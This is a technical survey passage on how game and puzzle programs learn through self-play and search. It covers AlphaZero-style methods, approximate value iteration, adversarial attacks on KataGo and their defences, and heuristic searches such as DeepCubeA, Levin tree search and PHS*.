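The calculation is trivial for a computer, but a neural network has trouble learning it from examples. In chess, someone who sees most of the board can usually make a fair guess at who is ahead. In Nim played with 100 heaps of one counter each, someone who can't see whether one particular heap remains has no clue who is winning, because that depends on whether the number of heaps left is odd or even. A network that has learned part of the rule therefore predicts no better than one that has learned nothing, so training has no partial success to build on.

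Wrong labels make this worse. Zhou and Riis report that a modest share of them can make a network's predictions of parity no better than guesses, and early self-play produces many, since weak players often lose won games. The loop then fails because the search backs up the value network's poor estimates and the policy learns nothing useful from the search. Near the end of a game, the search can reach the final position and get a correct answer, but the network can't extend those answers to larger positions. Zhou and Riis's program became proficient only with fewer than 10 heaps, though they had expected 50 or more to be feasible. Changing the training settings hardly helped.

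A program is a champion if it gets the best possible result from the usual starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in any legal position. Suppose a Nim game starts with one heap of 2 counters and 100 heaps of 1. The first player wins by taking both counters from the large heap. Every move after that removes one heap of 1, so neither player can make a mistake. A program that memorizes the first move is a champion at this game without having learned anything about parity.

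In chess, search usually but not always makes up for such gaps. Zhou and Riis describe a position in which White could force checkmate in five moves, taken from a game between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Leela's policy network gave a different move a higher probability, and its search had not found the mate after examining more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis say a conventional alpha-beta search would usually find such a mate almost at once.

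### Learning values from a single step

AlphaZero waits until the end of a game to learn how good a position was. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, by Raphaël Boige, Amine Boumaza and Bruno Scherrer, tests a simpler target that comes from looking one move ahead. The method, approximate value iteration (AVI), has a value network but no policy network. The target for position s is

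y(s) = max over a of [R(s,a) − γV(s′)]

where s′ is the position after move a, R is the result if the move ends the game and zero otherwise, and γ is the discount factor. V is always the value for the player about to move, so the minus sign converts the opponent's value into the player's own. If three moves lead to positions that are worth 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1 to the opponent, the target is 0.2.

1. The program plays against itself, usually choosing the move with the best one-step value but moving at random 30 per cent of the time.
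2. It stores each position with its target, using a fixed copy of the network.
3. It trains the network on a random selection of stored positions.
4. It copies the new weights and plays again.

The true results would spread back from the end of the game by one ply per round if an exact table covered every position, so a game of at most h plies would need at most h rounds. There was good reason to expect the method to fail with a neural network, because it then combines the three ingredients that Sutton and Andrew Barto call the "deadly triad".

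- **Function approximation.** A change to one position's estimate also changes the estimates for others.
- **Bootstrapping.** The targets contain the network's own estimates, which can make both diverge, as in the earlier worked example.
- **Off-policy learning.** The program learns the values of one way of playing from games played in another. Here the targets assume the best move, but almost a third of the moves are random.

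The third ingredient removes a check on the other two. When a program plays the moves it is evaluating, it keeps reaching the positions it overrates and seeing what follows. Training on other games may visit those positions too rarely to correct the estimates, while updates from other positions keep pushing up the shared weights.

None of the 20 AVI training runs on Connect Four or the 20 on Hex diverged. Boige and colleagues suggest that alternating between players may help prevent divergence. In a one-player problem, choosing the highest of several noisy estimates tends to push values up at every step. In a two-player game, an overestimate for one side becomes an underestimate for the other a ply earlier, so errors may partly cancel. They did not test this hypothesis.

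They compared AVI with their own version of AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Hex on a 7 by 7 board. Both methods used the same network body, number of positions and number of training updates. The published settings imply about 150 million positions, roughly 300 times as many as in Kong and colleagues' Connect Four runs. Solvers provided the true values.

AlphaZero's value errors shrank as its searches got longer, but with 512 simulations per move they were still larger than AVI's in both games. Part of this gap probably comes from the training targets. AlphaZero learns how often a position wins when both players make exploratory moves, whereas AVI learns to estimate the value under best play. The main test positions also came from random play, which AVI's training games resemble more closely than AlphaZero's do.

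AVI's moves were competitive too, although it looked only one move ahead. Against AlphaZero with 512 simulations, it scored 45.5 per cent in Connect Four and 69 per cent in Hex. The training times below are approximate because the machines varied.

| | AVI | AlphaZero, 32 simulations | AlphaZero, 512 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, Connect Four | 2 hours | 3 hours | 2 days |
| Training, Hex | 20 hours | 20 hours | 4 days |
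| Network evaluations per move, Connect Four | up to 7 | 32 | 512 |
| Network evaluations per move, Hex | up to 49 | 32 | 512 |

For a third test, Boige and colleagues made synthetic games by building random trees from the top down, so that they knew the value of every position. AVI's values were again more accurate than AlphaZero's. But in deep trees with only two moves per position, AVI had less of an advantage in choosing moves, because AlphaZero's search could make up for its less accurate values.

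Boige and colleagues tested whether better values also help a search by putting AVI's value network inside AlphaZero's MCTS and keeping AlphaZero's policy network. At every search length they tried, this combination made fewer errors, as judged by the solvers, than AlphaZero's own policy and value networks. Running two separate networks makes it slow, so they treat it as a test rather than a practical player.

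They repeated this test on Othello and 9 by 9 Go, for which no practical solver exists. The opponent was MiniZero, an independently trained AlphaZero-style program that ran 200 simulations per move. AVI, looking one move ahead, lost to MiniZero in both games. But MiniZero played better when its search used AVI's values instead of its own.

Search may therefore matter more for choosing moves than for learning values, at least in board games of this size. Hamrick and colleagues had found that full search produced better targets than one step of look-ahead in MuZero, but those targets also trained a policy, and most of their tasks were not two-player games. Nobody has yet shown that AVI works for chess or full-size Go. Every target requires evaluating every legal move, which takes a lot of compute when there are hundreds, and random moves may not explore well enough in games where winning lines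 are rare.

Quentin Cohen-Solal's Descent, published in a journal in 2026, learns minimax values. It computes its training targets with a best-first minimax search, which always expands the most promising position, rather than looking only one step ahead.

### Beating KataGo with bad Go

KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019, learns in much the same way as AlphaZero but more efficiently. It is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs purely to beat KataGo.

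Their adversary started with random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo, learning only from its own side of each game. An ordinary AlphaZero-style search assumes the opponent chooses moves the way the program does. The adversary's search instead drew the opponent's moves from KataGo's policy network, so it could find moves that are bad in general but work against KataGo. The adversary could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. It trained first against an early, weak version of KataGo, moved on to later versions as it started to win, and then faced KataGo with longer and longer searches.

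Training the first adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did not search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

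They trained again against the patched program, this time using about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's own training. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and often fell sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary won every game when KataGo played without search, and 97 per cent when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best humans in normal play.

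The same adversary loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in an ordinary game. One of Wang's co-authors, a skilled Go player, learned the adversary's method by studying its game records and then used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

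### Why more search was not enough

KataGo's developer explained the weakness in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on the attack, saying that self-play covers ordinary races between groups of stones reasonably well, but rings are rare and what the network learns from other positions does not carry over to them. Large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000, according to an estimate in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Judging them correctly would probably take up network capacity that is more useful for other positions.

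Self-play also doesn't expose the gap, because both players use the same network and neither sets a trap whose value that network fails to recognize. If a ring appears by chance, the player who could capture it may overlook the capture, and the result then reinforces the network's mistake.

Longer searches help because they can reach the capture itself, where the rules show that the stones are lost. Until then, the search relies on the value network. MCTS averages out errors that differ from leaf to leaf, but here nearly all the leaves contain the same ring, so they share the same error. The search may also reach the capture too late to save the stones. The adversary's win rate against the original network fell from 97 per cent at 4,096 simulations to 82 per cent at one million and 72 per cent at ten million, though the last two figures are based on only 50 games each. Ten million simulations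 take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08 per cent of its self-play games to start from positions in which the ring attack was under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but training it further against the new networks produced variants that could beat them. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports further rounds of defence and attack.

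| KataGo network | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The figure for December 2023 with the longer search comes from *Beyond the Board*. Every defended network in the table lost a substantial share of its games to an adversary trained to beat it. The adversaries differed, so the results do not show a steady trend in KataGo's resistance. The May 2024 network is the most recent one with a published result against such an adversary.

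Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, predicting that it can capture one in return. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's that had seemed dead survives. The attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the repetition rule. The rule almost never matters, and the same shape is usually harmless. The trap is only two or three moves deep, so longer searches avoid it more easily than they avoid the ring attack.

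A second defence made KataGo harder to attack but did not remove the underlying weakness. Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and quickly learned to beat it more than 95 per cent of the time. But the final adversary won 42 per cent of games when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation, won 81 per cent at 512 simulations but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

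The adversaries from all nine rounds used rings that varied in size, position and the stones inside. People hardly notice these differences, but KataGo's defence against one variation did not carry over to others. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, which limited how many kinds KataGo could train against.

The third defence replaced the network. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network, which applies small pattern detectors across the board, might learn to judge whether a group is alive using a local test that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore used self-play alone to train a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top humans with 32,768 simulations per move. A retrained ring adversary beat it in 78 per cent of games even when the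 transformer used twice as many simulations.

Wu's own assessment, as Scientific American quotes it, is that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

### Starting games somewhere else

AlphaZero starts every training game from the opening position and varies its moves mainly early in the game, so the later positions it sees are much less varied. But its search has to evaluate many late positions that neither player would choose to reach. TreeStrap had addressed this problem in chess.

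Trudeau and Bowling's Go-Exploit, introduced in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, starts many of its training games from stored earlier positions. One version stores positions from its games, and another stores positions that the search examined, which may never have occurred in a game. Go-Exploit then plays on from the chosen position as AlphaZero would, including a few random choices at the start. This lets it explore late positions without playing badly to reach them, and because the games are shorter, it finishes more of them and has more results to learn from. In Connect Four, Go-Exploit completed more than 323 games in each round of training, compared with AlphaZero's 147.

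After training, the versions won 59 to 64 per cent of their games against AlphaZero in Connect Four and 64 to 67 per cent in 9 by 9 Go. They also better predicted the results of games played from the opening position, the only kind AlphaZero had trained on. In 9 by 9 Go their squared errors were 0.21 to 0.24, compared with AlphaZero's 0.29. These errors measure how well a program predicts its own games, so they are weaker evidence of correct play than a comparison with a solver.

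KataGo already varies its openings and occasionally branches off from a game to try a different move. In Connect Four, a scheme like this helped AlphaZero less than Go-Exploit's method did. But Go-Exploit might not have prevented the attacks on KataGo, because its stored positions still come from the program's own games and searches. If a large ring never appears in those games or searches, it won't be among the stored positions. KataGo's developer did add positions with rings by hand, but only after someone else had discovered the weakness.

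Even good coverage in training helps only as far as the network can generalize from it. Training can't visit every arrangement of 100 Nim heaps, so a network that fails to learn parity will fail on most of them. Rings in Go pose a milder version of this problem. KataGo's developer says they differ in size, in the empty points inside them, and in the groups they are racing to capture. These differences combine into far too many cases to practise one by one. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate attacks that take less computation, or replacing self-play with training against a population of different opponents, which might find such weaknesses without human help.

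## Puzzles with one player, 1990 to 2026

A program can learn from self-play before it plays well, because even a game between two beginners produces a winner. A puzzle has a goal instead of an opponent, and a beginner may never reach it. Only one of the Rubik's cube's 4.3 × 10^19 states is solved, and random turns almost never lead there. A search that runs out of time returns no outcome and doesn't show whether the program was two moves from the goal or twenty. Self-play also kept the difficulty close to the program's level, whereas a puzzle doesn't get easier for a weak solver. A program that learns puzzles therefore needs another source of problems that it can just manage to solve.

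Search is simpler in a one-player puzzle than in a two-player game because no opponent can interfere with the plan, so finding a single path to the goal is enough.

### Choosing which state to expand

A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, is a best-first search. It keeps a list of the states it has reached but not yet expanded, and always expands the one with the lowest value of

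f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the length of the path from the start to state n, usually counted in moves, and h(n) is the heuristic's estimate of the remaining length. Their sum estimates the length of a whole solution through n. Weighted A* multiplies h by a weight w above 1, and greedy best-first search uses only h.

Suppose a program has reached state X in 6 moves, with an estimated 5 to go, and state Y in 2 moves, with an estimated 8 to go.

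| Search | Formula | X | Y | Expands first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | g + h | 11 | 10 | Y |
| Weighted A*, w = 1.5 | g + 1.5h | 13.5 | 14 | X |
| Greedy best-first | h | 5 | 8 | X |

A* goes back to Y because the solution through Y looks shorter. The other two continue from X, which looks closer to the goal. They usually reach a solution sooner, but it may be longer.

If the heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates, A* finds a shortest solution and weighted A* finds one at most w times as long. Greedy search has no such limit. A trained network is rarely guaranteed to be admissible, so programs with learned heuristics lose these bounds, and their designers have to measure how long the solutions are.

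### Correcting the heuristic on the way

Richard Korf's LRTA* (Learning Real-Time A*), published in 1990, improves its heuristic while it is still looking for the goal. It doesn't plan a whole path. From the current state s it looks one move ahead, makes the move with the lowest total, and stores that total as the new estimate for s:

h(s) ← min over s′ of [c(s,s′) + h(s′)]

where c(s,s′) is the cost of moving to s′. This is a backed-up value for one player, with no opponent's turn in between.

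Suppose a robot stands on square Q, between a dead end P, estimated to be 2 moves from the goal, and an open square R, estimated to be 3 moves away. The route through P looks like 3 moves and the route through R looks like 4, so the robot sets Q's estimate to 3 and moves to P. It can only go back to Q from there, so it raises P's estimate to 1 + 3 = 4. At Q, the route through P now looks like 5 moves and the route through R still looks like 4, so the robot sets Q's estimate to 4 and moves to R. If the initial estimates are admissible and the robot repeats the trip often enough, the estimates along its route become exact.

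LRTA* stores its corrected heuristic values in a table with one entry per state, so, like Samuel's rote learning, it does not improve its estimates for states it has never visited.

### The Bootstrap process

Jabbari Arfaee, Zilles and Holte (2011) instead trained a heuristic function on solutions their program had found. Their Bootstrap process starts with a weak heuristic and unsolved problems.

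1. Search every unsolved problem with the current heuristic, stopping each search at a time limit, which is one second at first.
2. For each problem solved, store every state on the solution path with the number of moves that remained from there.
3. If the round solved more than 75 new problems, train a new heuristic on the stored states and remove the solved problems from the collection.
4. Otherwise, keep the heuristic and double the time limit.
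5. Repeat until fewer than 75 problems remain or the limit passes 512 seconds.

(Later versions count expansions instead of seconds and raise the limit only when a round solves nothing new.)

The name is confusing because "bootstrapping" can also mean training on a program's own estimates. This process instead trains on the lengths of real paths to the goal. The heuristic affects only which problems the search solves and which paths it finds.

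Unless the collection contains problems of varying difficulty, the first round solves nothing within any practical search limit. When that happens, the program generates easier problems by taking random walks backwards from the goal, trains on those, and lengthens the walks until the heuristic is good enough to solve the original collection.

The conference version, *Bootstrap Learning of Heuristic Functions*, reports tests on three kinds of puzzle. In the 15-puzzle and 24-puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles into order on a 4 by 4 or 5 by 5 grid with one empty space. In the pancake puzzle, the player sorts a stack by flipping over its top part. In the blocks world, the player restacks blocks one at a time. The network had only three hidden units, and most of its inputs were the values of weak heuristics. The table compares the heuristic from the first round with the final one when training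 on the collection of 5,000 problems.

| Puzzle | States generated, first | States generated, final | Extra solution length, first | Extra solution length, final | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-puzzle | 389,000 | 10,100 | 1.2% | 7.7% | 2 hours |
| 24-puzzle | 1.3 billion | 5.2 million | 5.4% | 9.6% | 18 days |
| 17 pancakes | 15 million | 30,000 | 2.4% | 7.1% | 2 hours |
| 24 pancakes | 24 million | 771,000 | 6.9% | 12.1% | 15 hours |
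| 15 blocks | 2.3 billion | 156,000 | 1.6% | 7.3% | 8 hours |

On the 15-puzzle, search with the starting heuristic had needed 133 million states per problem. In every puzzle, more rounds made the search faster and the solutions longer, probably because of the training targets. When a solution is longer than necessary, training on it makes the heuristic overestimate the remaining distance. The search then becomes greedier and finds longer solutions, which become the next round's targets.

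Jabbari Arfaee and colleagues aimed only to come close to the best heuristics of the day from a much weaker start. An earlier system with larger, hand-chosen lookup tables solved the 24-puzzle with 582,000 states and solutions only 3.7 per cent longer than optimal. Eighteen days of preparation is also a long time for someone with just one puzzle to solve. In a thesis, Jabbari Arfaee (2010) describes a variant that works on a single problem during learning, starting another attempt whenever a new heuristic is ready. It solved large problems in much less time than the full process took.

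### DeepCubeA

DeepCubeA needs no solved problems for training. Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2019), in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search*, start from the solved cube and apply between 1 and 30 random turns to get each training state. The target for a state s is

y(s) = min over a of [1 + J(s′)]

where s′ is the state after turn a and J is the network's estimate, fixed at 0 for the solved cube. This is Korf's update with a network in place of the table. It is also the one-player form of the one-step target that approximate value iteration later used in Connect Four and Hex.

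Scrambling only ensures that training includes states near the goal, whose value is fixed at 0. Training first gives states one turn away the value 1, then uses those values to give states two turns away the value 2, and correct estimates spread outwards. The number of turns in the scramble is not used as the target because it can overstate the distance to the goal. Two random turns may cancel out, and a scramble of 30 turns always has a shorter solution, since no cube is more than 26 quarter-turns from solved.

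DeepCubeA keeps its training targets steady by computing them with a frozen copy of the network, which it replaces only when the training error falls below a threshold. When Agostinelli and colleagues replaced the copy without waiting for the error to fall, performance eventually stopped improving and sometimes became unstable. The network was trained on 10 billion states in 36 hours.

To solve a cube, the program runs weighted A* with w of about 1.7. It expands the 10,000 best states on its list at once, so graphics processors can evaluate all the successors of those states together.

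DeepCubeA solved every test problem. The table compares it with solvers that always find a shortest solution using pattern databases, which are lookup tables of exact distances for simplified versions of a puzzle.

| Test | Shortest solution found | DeepCubeA's time | Exact solver's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's cube, 1,000 scrambles | 60.3% | 24 s | 2.2 s |
| Rubik's cube, 3 hardest known states | 100% | 19 s | 13,561 s |
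| 15-puzzle, 500 scrambles | 99.4% | 10 s | 0.002 s |
| 15-puzzle, 17 hardest states | 17.6% | 69 s | 1 s |
| 24-puzzle, 500 scrambles | 97.0% | 19 s | 4,240 s |

When DeepCubeA's solution to a cube was not the shortest, it was two or four moves too long. The exact solver was much faster on ordinary cubes and on the 15-puzzle, but its cube tables took up 182 gigabytes and its design used a good deal of group theory. DeepCubeA's network took up 0.06 gigabytes, and its method needed no group theory. Learning was most useful in the 24-puzzle and larger puzzles, where exact search takes hours or never finishes. DeepCubeA needed a separate network for each puzzle and each size, unlike planners that can handle larger problems than they trained on.

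### Why Monte Carlo tree search was dropped

DeepCubeA's predecessor, DeepCube, copied AlphaZero's design, including MCTS. Agostinelli and colleagues dropped MCTS from DeepCubeA because it was slow and often returned solutions many moves longer than necessary.

Computing the training targets by looking two turns ahead instead of one gave about the same final performance, but training took five times as long, even with 20 graphics processors generating data instead of six. A network of the same design, trained on exact distances from the optimal solver, gave more accurate estimates for heavily scrambled cubes, but greedy search with it did worse on cubes scrambled fewer than 20 times. At least on the cube, then, one step of look-ahead was enough for learning, and the rest of the search took place during solving.

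*Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (Orseau and Lelis, 2021) gives a reason why MCTS suits puzzles badly. The PUCT score of a state changes whenever the search visits it or one of its neighbours, so the program can't keep its states in a sorted list. It has to walk down from the root before every expansion, and in a deep tree the total work can grow with the square of the number of expansions. Averaging over many simulations makes sense against an opponent or dice, but a program that knows the effect of every move needs to find a path to the solution only once.

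### Levin tree search

A* and its variants make no use of a policy. Levin tree search, which Orseau, Lelis and two colleagues introduced in 2018, uses nothing else. The probability π(n) of a state is the product of the policy's probabilities for all the moves leading to it. The search always expands the state with the lowest value of

(d(n) + 1) / π(n)

where d(n) is the number of moves from the start. It therefore prefers paths that are short and that the policy considers likely.

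The same formula guarantees that the search expands at most C states if the solution it finds has cost C. Every state expanded before the solution costs at most C. These states form a tree, and the path from the root to each leaf n contains at most C × π(n) states. Adding up the number of states on each path counts every expanded state at least once. The probabilities of the leaves add up to at most 1, so the total is at most C.

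If the policy gives each correct move in a 10-move solution a probability of 0.5, the bound is 11 / 0.5^10 = 11,264 expansions. At 0.9 per move, the bound is 11 / 0.9^10, or about 32. If nine moves have a probability of 0.9 and one has 0.01, that single bad judgement raises the bound to about 2,840.

Orseau and Lelis proved that for any policy there are trees in which every search method needs nearly as many expansions as the upper bound. No search can do much better in general without a better policy or other information, such as a heuristic.

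### Adding a heuristic to the policy

Policy-guided heuristic search (PHS) supplies that information. Let g be the number of states on the path so far, including the first, which is the same as d + 1. The cautious version, PHS-h, replaces g in the Levin cost with the estimated length of the whole solution:

(g + h) / π

If the heuristic is admissible, this keeps the guarantee and can only improve the bound. But the formula still divides by the probability of the path so far, whereas the work depends on the probability of the finished path, which is usually far smaller. PHS* estimates that as well. If g steps have led to a probability π, then g + h steps at the same average rate will lead to π^((g+h)/g), and the cost becomes

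(g + h) / π^(1 + h/g)

Suppose state A has g = 4, π = 0.1 and h = 2, while state B has g = 4, π = 0.2 and h = 6.

| Search | Cost of A | Cost of B | Expands first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin tree search | 40 | 20 | B |
| PHS-h | 60 | 50 | B |
| PHS* | 190 | 559 | A |

The policy assigns B a higher probability, but B is three times as far from the goal, and PHS* accounts for the drop in probability at each remaining step. This loosens its guarantee, since PHS* may rate a good path as worse than it is.

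Both parts of the guide learn through the Bootstrap process. The heuristic's target is the number of moves that remained on the solution found. The policy learns to make the moves of that solution more probable, with a gradient of

L × ∇log(1/π(n*))

where n* is the solution state and L is the number of expansions the search needed. A problem that took 2,000 expansions therefore counts 20 times as much as one that took 100. AlphaZero's policy learned to match the visit counts of a search. Here the policy learns directly to reduce the search's own workload, or at least a rough approximation of it.

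### Sokoban, The Witness and the 24-puzzle

Orseau and Lelis compared seven searches on three puzzles: Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back; a puzzle from the video game The Witness, in which the player draws a line across a 4 by 4 grid to separate cells of different colours; and the 24-puzzle. Each search trained its own network from random weights for seven days without graphics processors, then attempted 1,000 new problems. Each table cell gives the number of problems solved and, in brackets, the average number of expansions for the solved problems.

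| Search | Sokoban | The Witness | 24-puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS with PUCT | 229 (10,021) | 1,000 (4,212) | 0 |
| Greedy best-first | 914 (5,040) | 290 (10,128) | 0 |
| A* | 995 (8,697) | 878 (9,022) | 3 (34,146) |
| Weighted A*, w = 1.5 | 1,000 (3,729) | 999 (18,345) | 1,000 (1,990) |
| Levin tree search | 1,000 (2,640) | 1,000 (520) | 9 (39,006) |
| PHS-h | 1,000 (2,130) | 1,000 (408) | 4 (58,692) |
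| PHS* | 1,000 (1,522) | 1,000 (782) | 1,000 (2,867) |

Only PHS* solved every puzzle. In The Witness, a useful heuristic was hard for the network to learn, so the searches that used a policy performed better. In the 24-puzzle, the heuristic mattered most, and weighted A* needed fewer expansions than PHS*. It also found shorter solutions, averaging 130 moves against 224 for PHS*.

Most of the failures on the 24-puzzle came from learning rather than from the final search. When Orseau and Lelis gave the other methods the network that PHS* had trained, MCTS went from solving 0 problems to 786, A* from 3 to 835, greedy search from 0 to 998, and Levin tree search from 9 to all 1,000. A search that solves no problems during training collects no data, so its network stays poor and it keeps failing.

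DeepCubeA needed about 1,050 expansions in Sokoban, fewer than any search in the table. But it used more than 30 times as many network parameters and 18 times as many training problems, and it generated its training states by playing the game in reverse, pulling boxes away from their targets.

### Training on the states that search visits

DeepCubeA trains on random scrambles, but a search tends to visit states with low estimates of the distance to the goal, including those whose estimates are far too low. *Beyond Single-Step Updates* (Hadar, Agostinelli and Shperberg, 2025) gives an example from the 35-puzzle, which has a 6 by 6 grid. In a state with nearly all the tiles in place, a network trained by a method like DeepCubeA's puts the goal about 3 moves away, while networks trained by the paper's method put it about 15 moves away. Researchers call a region of such underestimated states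 a depression, and a search that enters one may expand most of it before getting out.

Their remedy is to run a short search of 10, 50 or 100 expansions from each scrambled state and to train on every state it expands. The target for each is

min over leaves l of [cost of the path to l + h(l)]

Suppose the best neighbour of a state has an estimate of 5, which makes the one-step target 6. If the short search finds the goal three moves away, the new target is 3. This target is based more on moves the program has checked and less on guesswork. Hadar and colleagues use plain A* for these searches because extra weight on the heuristic would make overestimates more likely.

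The idea resembles TreeStrap, which also trained on states inside the search tree. In a puzzle, however, sliding a tile back and forth returns to the same state, so passing values up from successor to parent could become circular. The program avoids this by running Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm backwards from all the leaves at once.

Hadar and colleagues also tested the short searches with ordinary one-step targets, to separate the effect of better targets from that of better training states. The longer targets made training faster in the 35-puzzle. They also usually helped in Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours. On the Rubik's cube, one-step targets did better after full training, as long as the training states came from searches. This fits DeepCubeA's finding that deeper look-ahead didn't improve the targets; at least on the cube, its training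 had lacked the right states.

The differences were largest when the search expanded one state at a time, because it then depended most on its heuristic. In that setting, the network trained only on scrambles solved 68.8 per cent of the cubes within ten minutes and generated about a hundred times as many states as the networks trained on search states with one-step targets. In Lights Out it never solved more than 13.2 per cent of the problems. The original DeepCubeA had solved them all, so the Lights Out comparison may exaggerate the difference. The repeated experiment put more weight on path length when solving and trained on about 1 billion states, a tenth as many as for the cube.

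### Learning from failed searches

The Bootstrap process discards every search that fails to reach the goal. Tuero, Buro and Lelis (2025), in *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals*, point out that such a search still contains paths from many states to many others. A path from one room to the next, for example, is a complete solution to a smaller problem.

The program divides the states of a failed search into clusters with many connections inside them and few between them. It picks a state from each of two neighbouring clusters and trains on the path between them. One network learns to propose the second state as a subgoal, and a low-level policy learns the moves that lead there. When the program solves a problem, it cuts the solution into pieces and trains on those too, and it also trains a high-level policy to learn which subgoals are worth pursuing.

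During a search, the program generates several subgoals for each state. The low-level policy gives move probabilities for each subgoal, and the high-level policy provides the weights for averaging them. If two subgoals have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and a move has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 under them, its overall probability is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. The result is an ordinary policy, so Levin tree search and PHS* can use it and keep their guarantees. An inaccurate subgoal only makes the policy worse, whereas some earlier programs moved directly from subgoal to subgoal and could miss a solution.

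Tuero and colleagues gave each method 16 hours to learn 10,000 hard training problems in each of three grid worlds. In CraftWorld the player gathers materials and makes tools from them, in BoulderDash the player collects diamonds to open an exit, and in the third the player visits every city and returns to the starting city.

| Search | CraftWorld | BoulderDash | City tour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted A* | 1,850 | 18 | 0 |
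| Levin tree search | 73 | 16 | 0 |
| PHS* | 54 | 19 | 0 |
| Levin tree search with subgoals | 9 | 31 | 10,000 |
| PHS* with subgoals | 9,985 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In a separate BoulderDash test, subgoals helped even when the program learned only from solved problems, and learning from failed searches as well helped further. But in Sokoban, subgoals slowed early training. Tuero and colleagues suspect that the clusters found there don't correspond to useful stages of a solution.

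### Starting the search again halfway

The Levin bound grows so quickly because probabilities multiply along the path. Rerooting, which Orseau and others proposed in 2024, in effect starts a new Levin search at every state the program expands, with the probability reset to 1. Each starting point has a weight that determines its share of the search effort.

For the same solution of 10 moves at a probability of 0.5 each, this method's bound with a single search from the start is 1 + (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 2,047 expansions. This is lower than 11,264 because the formula adds up the inverse probabilities along the path, which counts shared stretches only once. If the program instead gives equal weight to the start and to the state halfway along the solution, and none to any other state, the sum for each half is 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62. Each search gets half the effort, so the bound is 1 + 2 ×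 62 = 125 expansions.

The program can't know in advance which state lies halfway, and if it spreads the weight evenly over thousands of states, each search gets almost nothing. Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, tested three ways to set the weights. One gives a state more weight the smaller its cluster, so that effort flows to newly reached regions. Another uses the learned heuristic, with a weight of

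exp(−αh(n)/h(start))

where α controls how strongly the search concentrates on states that look close to the goal. The third adds the two weights together.

Unlike the subgoal program, none of these methods has to generate pictures of future states. To test whether this matters, Tuero and colleagues filled more and more of the BoulderDash grid with dirt, which disappears when the player walks over it. Dirt is irrelevant to the task, but the subgoal network has to reproduce it. The table gives the hours of computing each method used during training on 10,000 problems. The number of problems solved is in brackets where it was only a small fraction of the total.

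| Share of dirt | PHS* with subgoals | Cluster weights | Heuristic weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| 20% | 137 | 20 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| 30% | 278 (11) | 73 | 8.4 | 17 |
| 50% | not reported | 317 (605) | 23 | 30 |

The heuristic alone was fastest here. It was less reliable across training runs in Sokoban, CraftWorld and the city tour, where a wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable. In those three domains, training was fastest and steadiest with the combined weights.

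The advantage in training didn't always carry over to new problems. After training, the combined version needed 1,736 expansions per Sokoban problem, while weighted A* needed 1,201 and found shorter solutions. In the city tour, PHS* with subgoals needed 46 expansions and the combined version needed 56. Rerooting mainly reduces the work of training a random network into a competent one.

### DeepXube

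*The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic* (Agostinelli, 2026) describes a free Python package that combines several of these methods. The user supplies the rules, a way to generate problems, a test for the goal and a network design. The package trains a heuristic with one-step or limited-horizon updates and solves new problems with searches such as batched weighted A*.

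DeepXube addresses both difficulties that puzzles present. It can start with problems generated by one random move and double the maximum number of moves whenever it solves half of the problems. This keeps the difficulty near its current ability, as self-play does in games. When a search fails, it can pick one of the deepest states reached and treat it as the goal, so that every search ends at some goal. This technique, called hindsight experience replay, requires a heuristic that takes the goal as an input, whereas DeepCubeA's network was trained for a single goal.

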